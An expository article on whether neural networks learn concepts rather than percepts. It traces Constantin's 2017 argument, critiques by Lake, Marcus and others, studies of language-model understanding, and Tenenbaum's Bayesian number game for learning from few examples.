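# Conceptual learning in AI systems and the question of general understanding

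## What it means to learn a concept

Conceptual learning means acquiring concepts from data or experience. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, the term distinguishes this from a simpler kind of learning, in which a system picks up only which outputs go with which inputs. Some people have long argued that neural networks, which underlie nearly all current AI systems, learn only in this simpler way. On this view, the networks match patterns but do not yet grasp concepts, and so remain far from general intelligence, meaning cognition at or above the human level. Sarah Constantin argued this in early 2017 on her blog, srconstantin, and expected general intelligence to require a conceptual breakthrough beyond scaling up and modifying the networks of the day. Much of the disagreement since then has been about what "concept" and "grasp" mean.

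### Concepts and percepts

Constantin distinguishes concepts from percepts. A percept is a cluster of data points that are alike by some measure of similarity. For example, all the images within a small Euclidean distance of a drawing of a stick figure form a percept. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. "Man", however, is a concept, because it has to keep referring to the same things when the raw data change.

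Her example of such a change is an upgrade in image size. Suppose a system has divided images of 64×64 pixels into men and everything else, and new images then arrive at 128×128. In greyscale, each image used to be a list of 4,096 numbers and is now a list of 16,384, so the old formula cannot compare a new image with an old one. A system with the concept "man" would still pick out the same men, because they have not changed.

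Comparisons between percepts can fail under much smaller changes. Suppose the stick figure consists of 100 black pixels (value 1) on a white page (value 0), and someone slides it sideways until none of its strokes overlaps the original. The two images now differ at 200 pixels, a Euclidean distance of about 14. A blank page differs from the original at only 100 pixels, a distance of 10, so by this measure the original is more similar to a blank page than to the shifted figure.

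Better measures of similarity avoid that problem, but as they improve, it becomes harder to distinguish percepts from concepts. Constantin once thought she knew how concepts worked, but later suspected that she had only been describing high-level percepts. Still, her contrast between the two yields a usable definition. A concept is a mental or internal category that applies to the same things even when the raw data change, and that a person or system can combine with other concepts and use in reasoning.

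Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe concepts as internal mental models of categories, situations and events, and of one's own internal state. These models include knowledge of cause and effect. Mitchell and Krakauer report that cognitive scientists still disagree about how far human concepts are innate and how much they depend on having a body, a language or a culture.

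### The jobs a concept does

It is easier to agree on what concepts are for. Mitchell and Krakauer say concepts let people predict, generalise, draw analogies, combine ideas, imagine how things might have gone differently and explain themselves to others. Dividing these abilities slightly differently is more convenient for testing machines. The concept "inside" is the example throughout.

- Recognising new cases: a coin in a pocket and a dot in a drawn circle are both inside something, though they look nothing alike.
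- Learning from few examples: two or three pictures are enough to get the idea.
- Combining: "the cup inside the bowl" differs from "the bowl inside the cup", and either can go inside a cupboard.
- Carrying over to new situations: a file can be inside a folder, and a clause inside a sentence.
- Supporting explanation and prediction: if the coin is inside a closed box, moving the box moves the coin.
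- Being revised or newly formed: a straw that sticks out of a glass may call for a new concept, "partly inside".

A system might do one of these jobs and none of the others. Mitchell and Krakauer's example is face recognition software, which can match faces without understanding that faces are parts of bodies, what expressions do in social life, or what it means to "face" an unpleasant situation. These jobs go together in people, but they may not in machines. The abstract of a talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal parts of the meaning of "concept" that earlier work mostly overlooked.

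### Training a neural network

A neural network is, in effect, a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it. It consists of nodes in layers. Each node takes in values from the layer before, multiplies each value by a number (the weight on that connection), adds up the results together with a constant, passes the sum through a simple function and hands the answer on. For a whole layer this comes to

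x_j = σ(W_j x_{j−1} + b_j)

where x_{j−1} holds the values coming in, W_j the weights, b_j the constants and σ the simple function. The most common choice of σ keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters, and whatever the network has learned lies in them.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, explains training with a network that sorts pictures into cats and non-cats. A picture of 28×28 pixels enters as a list of 784 numbers, and a probability for each label comes out. At the start the weights are random and the answers worthless. The training program feeds in a picture whose label it has, and measures how far the network's answer is from that label; this measure of error is the loss, L. It then calculates for every weight w whether a small increase would raise or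 lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Researchers call the calculation backpropagation and the repeated shifting gradient descent. After a great many pictures the answers are mostly right. Nobody has told the network about whiskers.

Researchers check whether a network has learned anything beyond its training pictures by trying it on test data, a separate set that it has not seen. This is necessary because a network can do well on its training data by memorizing it. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which modern networks fitted random labels perfectly, although random labels contain nothing to learn. The same kind of network did well on new examples when it was trained on real labels.

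The cat network learns a surface that divides the space of all possible pictures, with cats on one side and everything else on the other. With the σ described above, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Freeborn accepts that this literally makes neural networks sophisticated curve fitters, but argues that they can still understand some of what they model. Both sides therefore accept the mathematics of training, which does not settle whether a fitted surface can amount to a concept of "cat".

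### From image and game networks to language models

The best-known neural networks of 2016 were specialized. Image networks took in pixels and output a label. Game networks took in the pixels of an arcade screen and output an estimate of how good each possible move would be. They learned by reinforcement, using the game score as the reward. After watching one play Breakout, Constantin called its learning creative but not conceptual.

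A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a mechanism called attention then adjusts that list based on the tokens that came before. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then only the equipment if "baseball" came earlier.

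In pretraining, the main phase of training, a model has a single task, predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. Models trained this way turned out to handle a vast range of tasks they had not been individually trained for.

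Developers then train the model further, or fine-tune it, on examples of instructions with good responses and on human ratings of its output. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, contrary to the common picture of a filter laid over a neutral core. Reasoning models go through an additional kind of fine-tuning, after which they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

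A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the model can still learn a task from examples in the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only while the examples remain in the model's input. "Learning a concept" can therefore mean either the slow adjustment of weights during training or learning within a single conversation, and a system might be good at one and poor at the other.

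### Two accounts of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer base their account of understanding on concepts. In their view, understanding language requires the concepts it describes, and statistical knowledge of how words go together does not supply them. They say human understanding moves towards compact causal models, as astronomy did when it went from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's account of planetary motion in terms of gravity. They describe such understanding as needing little data, few assumptions and clear causal dependencies. They concede that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that their survey does not supply one, and proposes a framework based on questions, answers and explanations.

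The main rival view is that understanding consists in what a system can do. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, call this the ability-based view and contrast it with model-based views, such as Mitchell and Krakauer's, on which understanding depends on what is inside the system. They trace the ability-based view partly to Wittgenstein. On this view, someone who can use the word "bottle" properly in different contexts understands it, whatever is in their head.

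Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who identifies understanding with the test score has to prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who looks at how the programs work will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time and the table does not. But a defender of the ability-based view can also favor EQUATION by widening the test to include times missing from the table, for which only EQUATION has an answer. The two accounts therefore often agree about cases, but they differ on whether success on a wide enough range of tests would be understanding or only evidence of it.

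### Performance and competence

On either account a test score can mislead. Performance is the score; competence is the ability that the test was meant to measure.

A system can do well on a test without having the concept that the test was meant to require. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test of argument comprehension in which the system reads a short argument, such as that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The system then chooses which of two statements fits the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. BERT, an early language model, came close to the human score. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, including "not", helped predict the right answer. When they altered the data so that these cues no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.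 A pattern that gives right answers on the test data without the required concept is called a shortcut.

The opposite, less familiar error is to conclude from a model's failure that it lacks a concept. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a puzzle in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what it holds. Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to them. This could mean that the model had no concept of belief. But Pi and colleagues (2025) traced many of the errors that models made on puzzles like this one to not knowing a fact about the physical world, that people can see what is in a transparent bag. When they stated this fact explicitly, many of the errors went away.

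When a language model uses external tools, its test score measures the competence of the model and its tools together. Lin cites a genomics test on which a model with access to online databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

### Four versions of the claim

The claim that neural networks "don't really have concepts" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

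The strongest version of the claim is that networks have no concepts, only more or less refined percepts. This version is closest to Constantin's. A network that had and used an internal category that stayed stable while the raw data changed would be evidence against it. Failures on particular tasks support it less than they may seem to. Keller and Eisenmann object to inferring from failure on one kind of task that a capacity is absent, because cognitive capacities come in degrees, including among people.

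On a milder view, networks have concepts, but shallow ones. Browning and LeCun, whom Mitchell and Krakauer quote, wrote in 2022 that systems trained on language alone are "doomed to a shallow understanding". The meaning of depth depends on the account of understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that on a model-based view, a deeper model contains more basic principles. Newton's laws, for example, are deeper than Kepler's because Kepler's follow from them. On an ability-based view, depth means succeeding more reliably or across a broader range of cases, including questions about what would have happened under different conditions.

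Some critics accept the concepts an AI system learns but object to its poor sample efficiency, meaning that it needs a lot of data or experience to reach a given level. Mitchell and Krakauer count the ability to learn from little data among the marks of human understanding, whereas the large language models they discuss had trained on billions or trillions of words. A network could learn inefficiently and still end up with excellent concepts.

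On the remaining version, networks have concepts, but those concepts are not general. Freeborn defends a form of this view, which he calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. He deliberately sets a low standard for understanding, requiring only an internal model that tracks real regularities in its target, has a stable connection to that target and supports reliable prediction. He argues that neural networks often meet this standard, but that what they learn tends to be split into separate fragments, each reliable in its own area, whereas a scientist would look for a few principles that apply everywhere.

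## Deep learning in 2016 and the argument that it could not learn concepts

In a January 2017 post, Constantin compared how fast computers had improved at different tasks, to find out how much difference deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) had made. In a February post, she gave a more theoretical argument for doubting that such networks would learn concepts. The benchmark results in the first post are a useful record of the systems the argument was about.

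### The record at the end of 2016

In the January post on srconstantin, Constantin found two areas where deep learning had clearly raised performance above the earlier trend, image recognition and speech recognition. On ImageNet, a competition in which programs sort photographs into about a thousand categories, accuracy jumped in 2012 with the winning entry from Geoffrey Hinton's group. Progress in recognizing conversational speech had been leveling off until 2011, when researchers began to combine deep networks with an older statistical method. By 2016, Microsoft had cut the word error rate on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded phone calls, to 6.3%.

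Deep learning had produced no such jump in written language. On analogy questions from the SAT, the US college admissions test, the best programs scored about as well as the average college applicant, but none of them used deep learning. Researchers first applied neural networks to a standard question-answering test in 2014, and the results did not greatly improve on the best models of 2013. The best program for recognising paraphrases used matrix factorization rather than deep learning.

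Translation was harder to judge. In 2016 Google introduced a neural version of its translation tool, with BLEU scores of 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the words of a translation overlap with those of a reference translation. Older systems had reached similar scores, but mostly on other language pairs, so the comparison is loose. Human judges, however, rated the neural translations 60–87% better. Constantin left open whether the neural systems had improved on the old ones or BLEU was a poor guide to quality.

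Computers had been getting better at strategy games for decades without deep learning. The best chess engines searched through possible moves, and Giraffe, a deep-learning engine from 2015, was only about as strong as the engines of the late 1990s. Constantin speculated that deep learning might suit sensory data such as images and sound better than symbols, and that people might do things with concepts and principles that the algorithms of the day could not.

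She had to correct one of her findings. The survey originally described progress in image recognition as slowing down, because accuracy was rising by fewer percentage points each year. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this has to happen to any system that gets close to perfect. In a follow-up post, Constantin plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate instead. Suppose that the error falls from 16% to 8%, then to 4%, then to 2%. Accuracy rises by 8 points, then 4, then 2, which looks like a slowdown, but −ln(error) rises by 0.69 each time. In general, if the error shrinks exponentially, e(t) = e₀ exp(−kt), then

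−ln e(t) = kt − ln e₀

which is a straight line. On this scale, ImageNet performance looked linear. Of six other image benchmarks, all showed a rising trend except possibly MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which the error rate had halved within five years of 1998 and then taken much longer to halve again.

Constantin concluded that more computing power and data should keep producing steady gains in the areas where deep learning worked. This removed one reason to think the method was nearing its limits. But it was little evidence about whether deep learning could learn concepts, since a lower error rate on a fixed set of photographs can come from better percepts.

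### What the Breakout agent had learned

The game-playing networks raised the question of concepts more directly. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. With enough practice, DeepMind's agent discovered the excellent strategy of digging a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind the wall.

Constantin watched a video of the agent and saw that the paddle did not move to where the ball was going to land, but made erratic, jerky movements that could not be optimal. She inferred that the agent did not know the law of reflection as a principle, so on srconstantin she called its learning creative but not conceptual. She saw the same thing in Pong, and thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, might also be finding patterns that people overlook without learning the regularities they recognize.

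The paddle's jerky movement is fairly weak evidence. Players earn no points for moving early or smoothly, so an agent that could predict the landing point perfectly could still move jerkily and arrive at the last moment without hurting its score. Changing the game and seeing how the agent plays would be more informative.

In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) describes a test by Kansky and colleagues (2017) at the company Vicarious. They tested a more efficient successor to the original Atari agent on versions of Breakout with small changes, such as a paddle at a different height or a wall in the middle of the screen. The agent failed, and Marcus concludes that it had never learned what a wall or a paddle was, only what to do in a narrow set of circumstances.

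This comes much closer to testing for a concept, because a concept must still apply to the same things when the raw data change. Rohrer described the limitation similarly in *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, a talk at a 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said that deep networks could find a pattern wherever it appeared in an image, but could not recognise things that differ in their raw pixels but are alike in some other way.

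Still, the paddle had been at the same height in every frame the agent trained on, so nothing in its training distinguished "the paddle" from "the bar at this height". The failure shows that this agent lacked a robust concept of the paddle, but not whether more varied training would have produced one.

### General methods for building narrow systems

The Atari work was less general than it looked, because the network that played Breakout could not play Pong. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) note in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that DeepMind used one algorithm for 49 games and reached human level or better on 29 of them, but trained a new network from scratch for each.

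Miles Brundage, who studied and forecast AI progress, wrote *AlphaGo and AI Progress* in March 2016, just before AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. He argued that progress so far had mostly been in "general approaches for building narrow systems rather than general approaches for building general systems". He thought the second kind of progress would require transfer learning, in which a system uses what it has learned from one task to learn another, and that transfer learning had not yet had a success comparable to the Atari results or AlphaGo. Constantin quoted this passage and agreed with it.

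But Brundage was more impressed than she was by what the networks had learned. He argued that they could represent high-level strategies in addition to doing what people dismissively called pattern recognition. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, but it played better than all earlier Go programs even when DeepMind switched the search off. He also pointed out that much of its strength came from hardware. The largest version used 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary ones, and adding hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional level.

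In his forecasts for 2017, Brundage was 95% confident that there would be no broadly human-level AI by the end of the year. He expected AI systems to have recognised gaps in common sense and to lack fluent, all-purpose language. He also saw a 70% chance of a really impressive result in transfer learning, so he evidently thought researchers might soon make progress on narrowness with methods they already had.

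### The ingredients that Lake and colleagues found missing

Lake and colleagues, who work in cognitive science, gave the most detailed diagnosis of the period. They distinguish two approaches to intelligence. In pattern recognition, learning means finding features that predict a label or a reward. In model building, it means constructing a model of the world, which the learner can then use to explain what it sees, imagine alternatives and plan. They regard human thought as fundamentally a matter of model building, and list the ingredients they think it needs:

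- Intuitive physics. At two months or earlier, infants expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other.
- Intuitive psychology. Infants expect other people to have goals and to pursue them efficiently.
- Compositionality, or building new ideas out of familiar parts. Someone who sees a strange two-wheeled vehicle can think of it as wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars.
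- Causality. A causal model resembles the process that produced the data. For a handwritten letter, this would be a sequence of pen strokes, as opposed to an arrangement of ink.
- Learning to learn. Experience with earlier tasks makes later, related ones easier.
- Fast thinking. People combine slow planning with quick, practised responses.

Neural networks were already good at quick responses. Lake and colleagues used two challenge problems to show what the networks still lacked. One was learning new handwritten characters, and the other was learning the Atari game Frostbite. People needed far less experience than the machines in both.

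Lake and colleagues also discussed a network that wrote captions for photographs. It often named the right objects but misdescribed what was happening, because it missed the forces at work, what the people were thinking or what was causing what. Another example was PhysNet, a system from Facebook that learned to predict whether a tower of two to four blocks would fall. It matched people on pictures of real towers and beat them on synthetic ones, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes and could make only that one kind of prediction. A person can also say what would happen if someone glued two of the blocks together, jolted the table or swapped a block for one made of lead. Lake and colleagues think people do this by running something like a rough physics simulation in their heads, which lets them answer new questions without new training.

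PhysNet illustrates how a model can score well on a test without fully grasping the concept behind it. It was at least as accurate as people at the task it was trained for, yet nobody would say it understood towers as well as they do.

Lake and colleagues thought that future neural networks might have these ingredients, and expected those networks to look very different from existing ones. They took no position on whether the ingredients are innate or learned. They agreed that comparing a person with an untrained network is unfair, since the person has years of relevant experience, but saw this as support for their argument. People never start from scratch, they argued, so a machine that is to learn as people do will need a similar head start.

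### The argument from predicate logic

Constantin's argument of February 2017 was more ambitious, because she wanted to explain why deep learning would not reach general intelligence without a conceptual breakthrough. The post on srconstantin is informal, but its main line of reasoning comes to this:

1. General intelligence involves making general statements, such as "All men are mortal". These require the quantifiers of predicate logic, "for all" and "there exists", which range over objects.
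2. To make such statements on the basis of raw data, a system needs concepts. Something has to determine which things count as men, and has to keep doing so when the data change.
3. It was not known how to assign probabilities to quantified statements in a way that respects the laws of probability.
4. Neural networks are restricted versions of probabilistic models. If nobody knows how to solve a problem with probabilistic models, nobody knows how to solve it with neural networks.
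5. So current networks could be capable of general intelligence only if they worked out how to represent objects by themselves, without people understanding how. Constantin was skeptical of this.

**Quantifiers.** Logics without quantifiers such as "all" can say that Socrates is mortal and that Plato is mortal. Given a complete list of men, they could also express "All men are mortal" by joining a statement about each man with "and". Quantifiers become indispensable when the list is open. Constantin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out in 2014 that we don't get a list of real objects in advance, as we do with the cast of a play.

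It is less clear that general intelligence depends on reasoning explicitly with such statements. Constantin herself cites the psychologist Piaget's view that people do not learn deductive reasoning until adolescence. If he was right, seven-year-olds cannot reason deductively, yet they have many concepts and learn about many subjects. Much of people's general knowledge is also not strictly universal. Marcus gives the example "dogs have four legs", which people accept even though some dogs have three.

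The claim that general statements need concepts seems right, and it is the strongest part of the argument. A system cannot learn that all men are mortal if what it counts as a "man" changes with the camera. The claim specifies what a concept has to do, but it does not imply that anyone must write the concept down. Russell suggested one way a machine might get from pixels to objects. Given a probabilistic model of how objects produce pixels, it can work backwards to infer which objects are there, though somebody or something still has to supply the model.

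**Probabilities.** Assigning probabilities to quantified statements really is difficult, as an extension of Constantin's example shows. Suppose someone has seen 999 men, all mortal, and began by treating every possible proportion of mortal men, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The probability that the next man is mortal is now 1000/1001. The probability that the next m men are all mortal is

1000 / (1000 + m)

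which is a half for the next thousand men and about one in a thousand for the next million. As m grows without limit, it goes to zero. So the person is almost certain about the next man, but gives no credence at all to "All men are mortal" if there is no limit to how many men there might be. More evidence will not help, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero.

Logicians had already worked on this problem. In 1964 Haim Gaifman introduced a condition that ties the probability of a universal statement to the probabilities of its instances:

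P(for all x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(t₁) and φ(t₂) and … and φ(tₙ)) as n → ∞

where t₁, t₂ and so on are names for the objects. The condition does not force the limit to be zero. Suppose that the person in the example had set aside a probability of 0.1 for the hypothesis that all men are mortal, and spread the other 0.9 evenly over the possible proportions. The chance of seeing 999 mortal men in a row on the even spread is 1/1000, so the probability of the universal hypothesis after seeing them is

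0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1000) ≈ 0.99

It has gone from 10% to 99%, as one would hope.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, prove that this can work for a whole language, not just one statement. They show that some probability assignments satisfy Gaifman's condition, allow evidence to confirm universal hypotheses, and agree with ordinary deduction when the probabilities are 0 and 1. Their results are for higher-order logic, which is more expressive than the predicate logic Constantin had in mind, and they mention that some were already known for the simpler case.

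Constantin also discusses logical induction, an algorithm from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and improves them over time. She says it can start from the axioms of first-order logic, or predicate logic, which suggests that it can assign probabilities to quantified sentences too.

So taken literally, her claim about probabilities was mistaken, though she cautiously said only that a method was "not necessarily known". Putting such methods into practice is still difficult. She describes logical induction as not very efficient, and Hutter and colleagues only briefly sketch how a working system might approximate their theory. Their theory also starts with names for objects and words for their properties, and does not explain how to get from a grid of pixels to the name "Socrates" or the word "man". This is the problem of concepts again,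 and the theory of probability does not make it harder or easier.

**Networks as probabilistic models.** In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, and new data change the distributions. An ordinary network is a restricted probabilistic model in the sense that it keeps only one value per weight, roughly the one that makes the training data most probable.

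However, these are probabilities over weights, and the difficulty was about probabilities over statements. A network does not need an explicit probability for "All men are mortal" to behave like someone who believes it. The critics did not think networks were too limited to represent the right behaviour. Marcus says that with infinite data, deep learning could represent any finite deterministic mapping from inputs to outputs, and Brundage says that a neural network can in principle represent any computable function.

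The bigger problem is that the argument bases its conclusion about what a type of model can do on what people know how to do with it. Nobody in 2012 could have written by hand a formula that tells cats from dogs in photographs, but training produced one. Constantin allowed an exception for efficiency and scale, since neural networks can be much larger and faster than other probabilistic models. She also accepted a commenter's point that some calculations that may fail in general probabilistic models work in networks without loops. These exceptions matter a great deal because developers went on to increase scale.

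The question is therefore whether training can find concepts that its designers could not specify. Constantin gave two reasons for doubt. The first was that image networks worked because people understood something about vision. Researchers knew that natural images are mostly smooth, and they took inspiration from the visual cortex. This is true, but it explains only part of the success. The main assumption that designers build into an image network is that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. They do not have to specify each layer, because networks trained to classify objects develop layers that respond first to edges, then to textures, then to parts, and finally to whole objects, as Lake and colleagues describe.

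Her other reason was an analogy with biology, where bigger drug-screening programs and more molecular data have not necessarily produced more successful drugs. She thought getting AI "by accident" from very large networks was about as likely as getting a cure for cancer by accident from huge amounts of biological data. An important difference is that a failed drug gives little indication of what to try next, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error.

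Human evolution also produced concepts without a designer who understood them. Lake and colleagues said they understood in principle how evolution could have built a brain with the ingredients on their list, by slow trial and error over millions of years. They doubted that deep learning would do the same, because evolution can change the structure of the brain, while gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure is fixed. They wrote that building the ingredients from scratch in that way "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available". This is a better objection than Constantin's because it concerns what training can find. It was still a conjecture, and they thought the opposite view deserved further exploration.

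### Replies, and what Constantin thought later

In April 2017 a critic replied that Constantin had offered little tangible evidence and that her case seemed to rest on people not knowing how to represent concepts mathematically. The critic argued that if networks could not learn concepts, some existing results ought to be surprising, and gave three examples.

DCGAN is a network that generates images from lists of numbers. Its developers averaged the lists behind many pictures of people with glasses and used the result to add glasses to a face without changing the rest of it. InfoGAN, a related system, learned to vary the rotation of a face separately from its other properties, though it was trained only on flat images and given no explicit information about three dimensions. OpenAI trained a third network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the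 review was positive or negative, which improved the network's predictions.

The sentiment unit is stronger evidence than the DCGAN result. With DCGAN, people chose "glasses" as the property to look for and did the averaging themselves. The network had organised its images in a way that made this work, but it did not obviously use the category for anything. The sentiment unit developed without labels, and the network used it for the task it was trained on. Even so, tracking the sentiment of reviews is much less than having a concept of sentiment that also applies to a face or a piece of music.

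The critic also proposed that people in the debate name in advance the problems that would demonstrate concept learning, and accept the result if a network solves them. Otherwise, they could keep redefining "concept" or decide after each success that the problem had never needed concepts. The proposal seems fair, although a problem can turn out to have a shortcut nobody had noticed.

One reply was that networks do learn concepts, but only ones suited to the task they are trained on. On this view, the network unsurprisingly tracked the sentiment of a review because sentiment helps predict the text, and if the unit that tracked it proved useful for other tasks, that would be mostly luck. Someone else argued that human concepts are completely general, because anyone who mentions something people supposedly cannot think about is already thinking about it. This shows only that people can refer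 to anything, not that they can understand it.

Critics who make this rejoinder no longer claim that networks have no concepts, only that their concepts are not general. How much that matters depends on the task. Concepts learned from Breakout are useful for Breakout, but predicting text, whether about medicine, cooking or law, is a single task that covers most of what people write about.

Constantin returned to the subject when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, she called its text "disturbingly good" and said it read naturally to anyone skimming. It made less sense on a careful reading. A made-up news story about unicorns, for example, gave them one horn and then four. This contradiction fitted her earlier complaint, but the fluency was new, since two years before she had found no sign that deep learning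 was beating the trend on language tasks.

Constantin expected general AI that acts as an agent to take more than ten years to develop, according to *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, another writer's summary of her later essay "Why I am Not An AI Doomer". The essay discusses whether language models would acquire adequate models of the world, and whether an AI's goals would survive a change in how it divides up the world. The second question applies the problem of the 64×64 and 128×128 images to goals. Constantin has since written in *Rethinking AI* that she "seriously underrated the AI industry". For example, she had not expected AI-trained industrial robots. She still thinks that humans and other mammals have a kind of agency, or goal-seeking, that current models lack.

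### Limits of the systems and limits of the method

Marcus published his critique in January 2018, when the systems were still much like those Constantin had described. He listed ten problems with deep learning. It needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, and had trouble with hierarchical structure, open-ended inference, prior knowledge, and telling cause from correlation. It was also opaque, assumed a stable world, was easy to fool, and was difficult to engineer with. Nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far", so he was mostly describing the state of the field at the time.

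Many of the failures from this period are evidence only about the particular systems tested. The Breakout agent could not cope with a raised paddle. PhysNet could judge only whether a tower would fall. Marcus also describes an experiment by Jia and Liang (2017) on sixteen systems that answered questions by finding the relevant words in a passage. Adding a misleading sentence to the passage reduced their average accuracy from 75% to 36%. Results like these show that the systems had learned something shallower than their scores suggested, but not that every network trained by gradient descent would do the same.

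Constantin thought people would probably have to understand how concepts work before they could train a machine to learn them. Lake and colleagues doubted that gradient descent in a fixed network could produce the ingredients they had listed. Marcus thought many of the problems he described, including the need for so much data and the poor transfer, could be seen as extensions of a single problem, that networks do not generalise beyond their "training space", the region around the examples they have learned from.

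His clearest illustration is an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to output whatever binary number they received, but used only even numbers for training. The networks did well on even numbers, including some they had not seen, and failed on all the odd ones. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would answer 14 (1110), copying every digit except the last. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the last output had never been 1 during training. The training examples fitted "copy the number" and "copy the number but end with 0" equally well, and the network learned the second rule.

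People would choose the first rule, and Marcus thinks this is because they can represent relationships between variables, as in algebra. He concluded that deep learning would have to work alongside other techniques. But a less drastic remedy might be to include odd numbers in the training data. Marcus considered broadening the training examples in this way, and thought it was more useful for images than for language.

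Developers broadened the training data most in language. Marcus had considered some common-sense questions outside the scope of deep learning, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Current language models answer these questions easily. This is strong evidence against the claim that such questions need entirely different tools, but weaker evidence against his claim about the training space. The models' training data includes a great deal of text about salads, shirts, pins and carrots, as well as Marcus's paper, so it is hard to say whether they have learned to go beyond their training examples or have had enough examples that they rarely need to.

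## Learning a concept from a few examples

People often learn a concept from one or two examples, while the neural networks of 2016 usually needed thousands. It is not obvious how people do this, because a few examples always fit a very large number of possible concepts.

### The number game

In the late 1990s the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum proposed an explanation and tested it with a guessing game. A computer program accepts only the numbers from 1 to 100 that fit a rule. The player sees a few accepted numbers, drawn at random, and guesses which others the program would accept.

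Suppose the first number is 16. The rule might be "even numbers", "powers of two", "numbers between 10 and 20" or something else. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, treats each possible rule as a hypothesis h, which is just a set of numbers, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable it is given the examples X:

P(h|X) ∝ P(h) · (1/|h|)ⁿ

Here |h| is the number of members in the set and n is the number of examples. The prior, P(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before the player sees any examples. A set that leaves out any of the examples gets a probability of zero.

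The second factor is the probability of drawing these examples if the hypothesis is true, so it favours small sets. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, but only 6 powers of two (leaving out 1). A random draw from the even numbers gives 16 one time in 50, and a random draw from the powers of two gives it one time in 6. Seeing 16 therefore favours "powers of two" by about 8 to 1. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is

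(50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800

If the rule were "even numbers", the first four examples would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. The prior still matters. Someone who started out thinking "even numbers" was ten times as likely as "powers of two" would find the two rules about equally likely after seeing 16, but would favour "powers of two" by about 480 to 1 after seeing all four numbers.

The model predicts whether the program will accept another number by adding up the probabilities of the hypotheses that contain that number. In Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online version of the model, the most probable rule when 16 is the only example is "powers of four", because that set has only three members. But its probability is only 0.33, so the predictions are spread across many numbers. The model assigns a probability of 0.74 to the program accepting 64, 0.36 to 8, 0.15 to 17 and almost zero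 to 87.

The eight people in Tenenbaum's experiment responded in much the same way. After seeing only 16, they rated most numbers fairly similarly, with 8 somewhat above 9, and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no neat rule, their ratings fell gradually with distance from those numbers. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version that ignored the sizes of the sets accounted for 74%, and one that always chose the smallest set that fit the examples accounted for 47%.

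Tenenbaum found the same pattern with invented words. People who saw one toy animal labeled "blicket" were unsure how broadly the word applied. People who saw three dalmatians with that label took it to mean dalmatians, because three dalmatians in a row would be a coincidence if the word meant "dog".

These results complicate Constantin's contrast between percepts and concepts. A player who has seen only 16 seems to group numbers by similarity, but after three more examples seems to apply a rule. In Tenenbaum's model, a single calculation produces both patterns, depending on how much uncertainty remains. So a system that generalises by similarity may just not have enough evidence to settle on a rule.

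The preference for small sets depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone had picked four numbers without regard to the rule and the program had accepted them all, the sizes of the sets would not matter.

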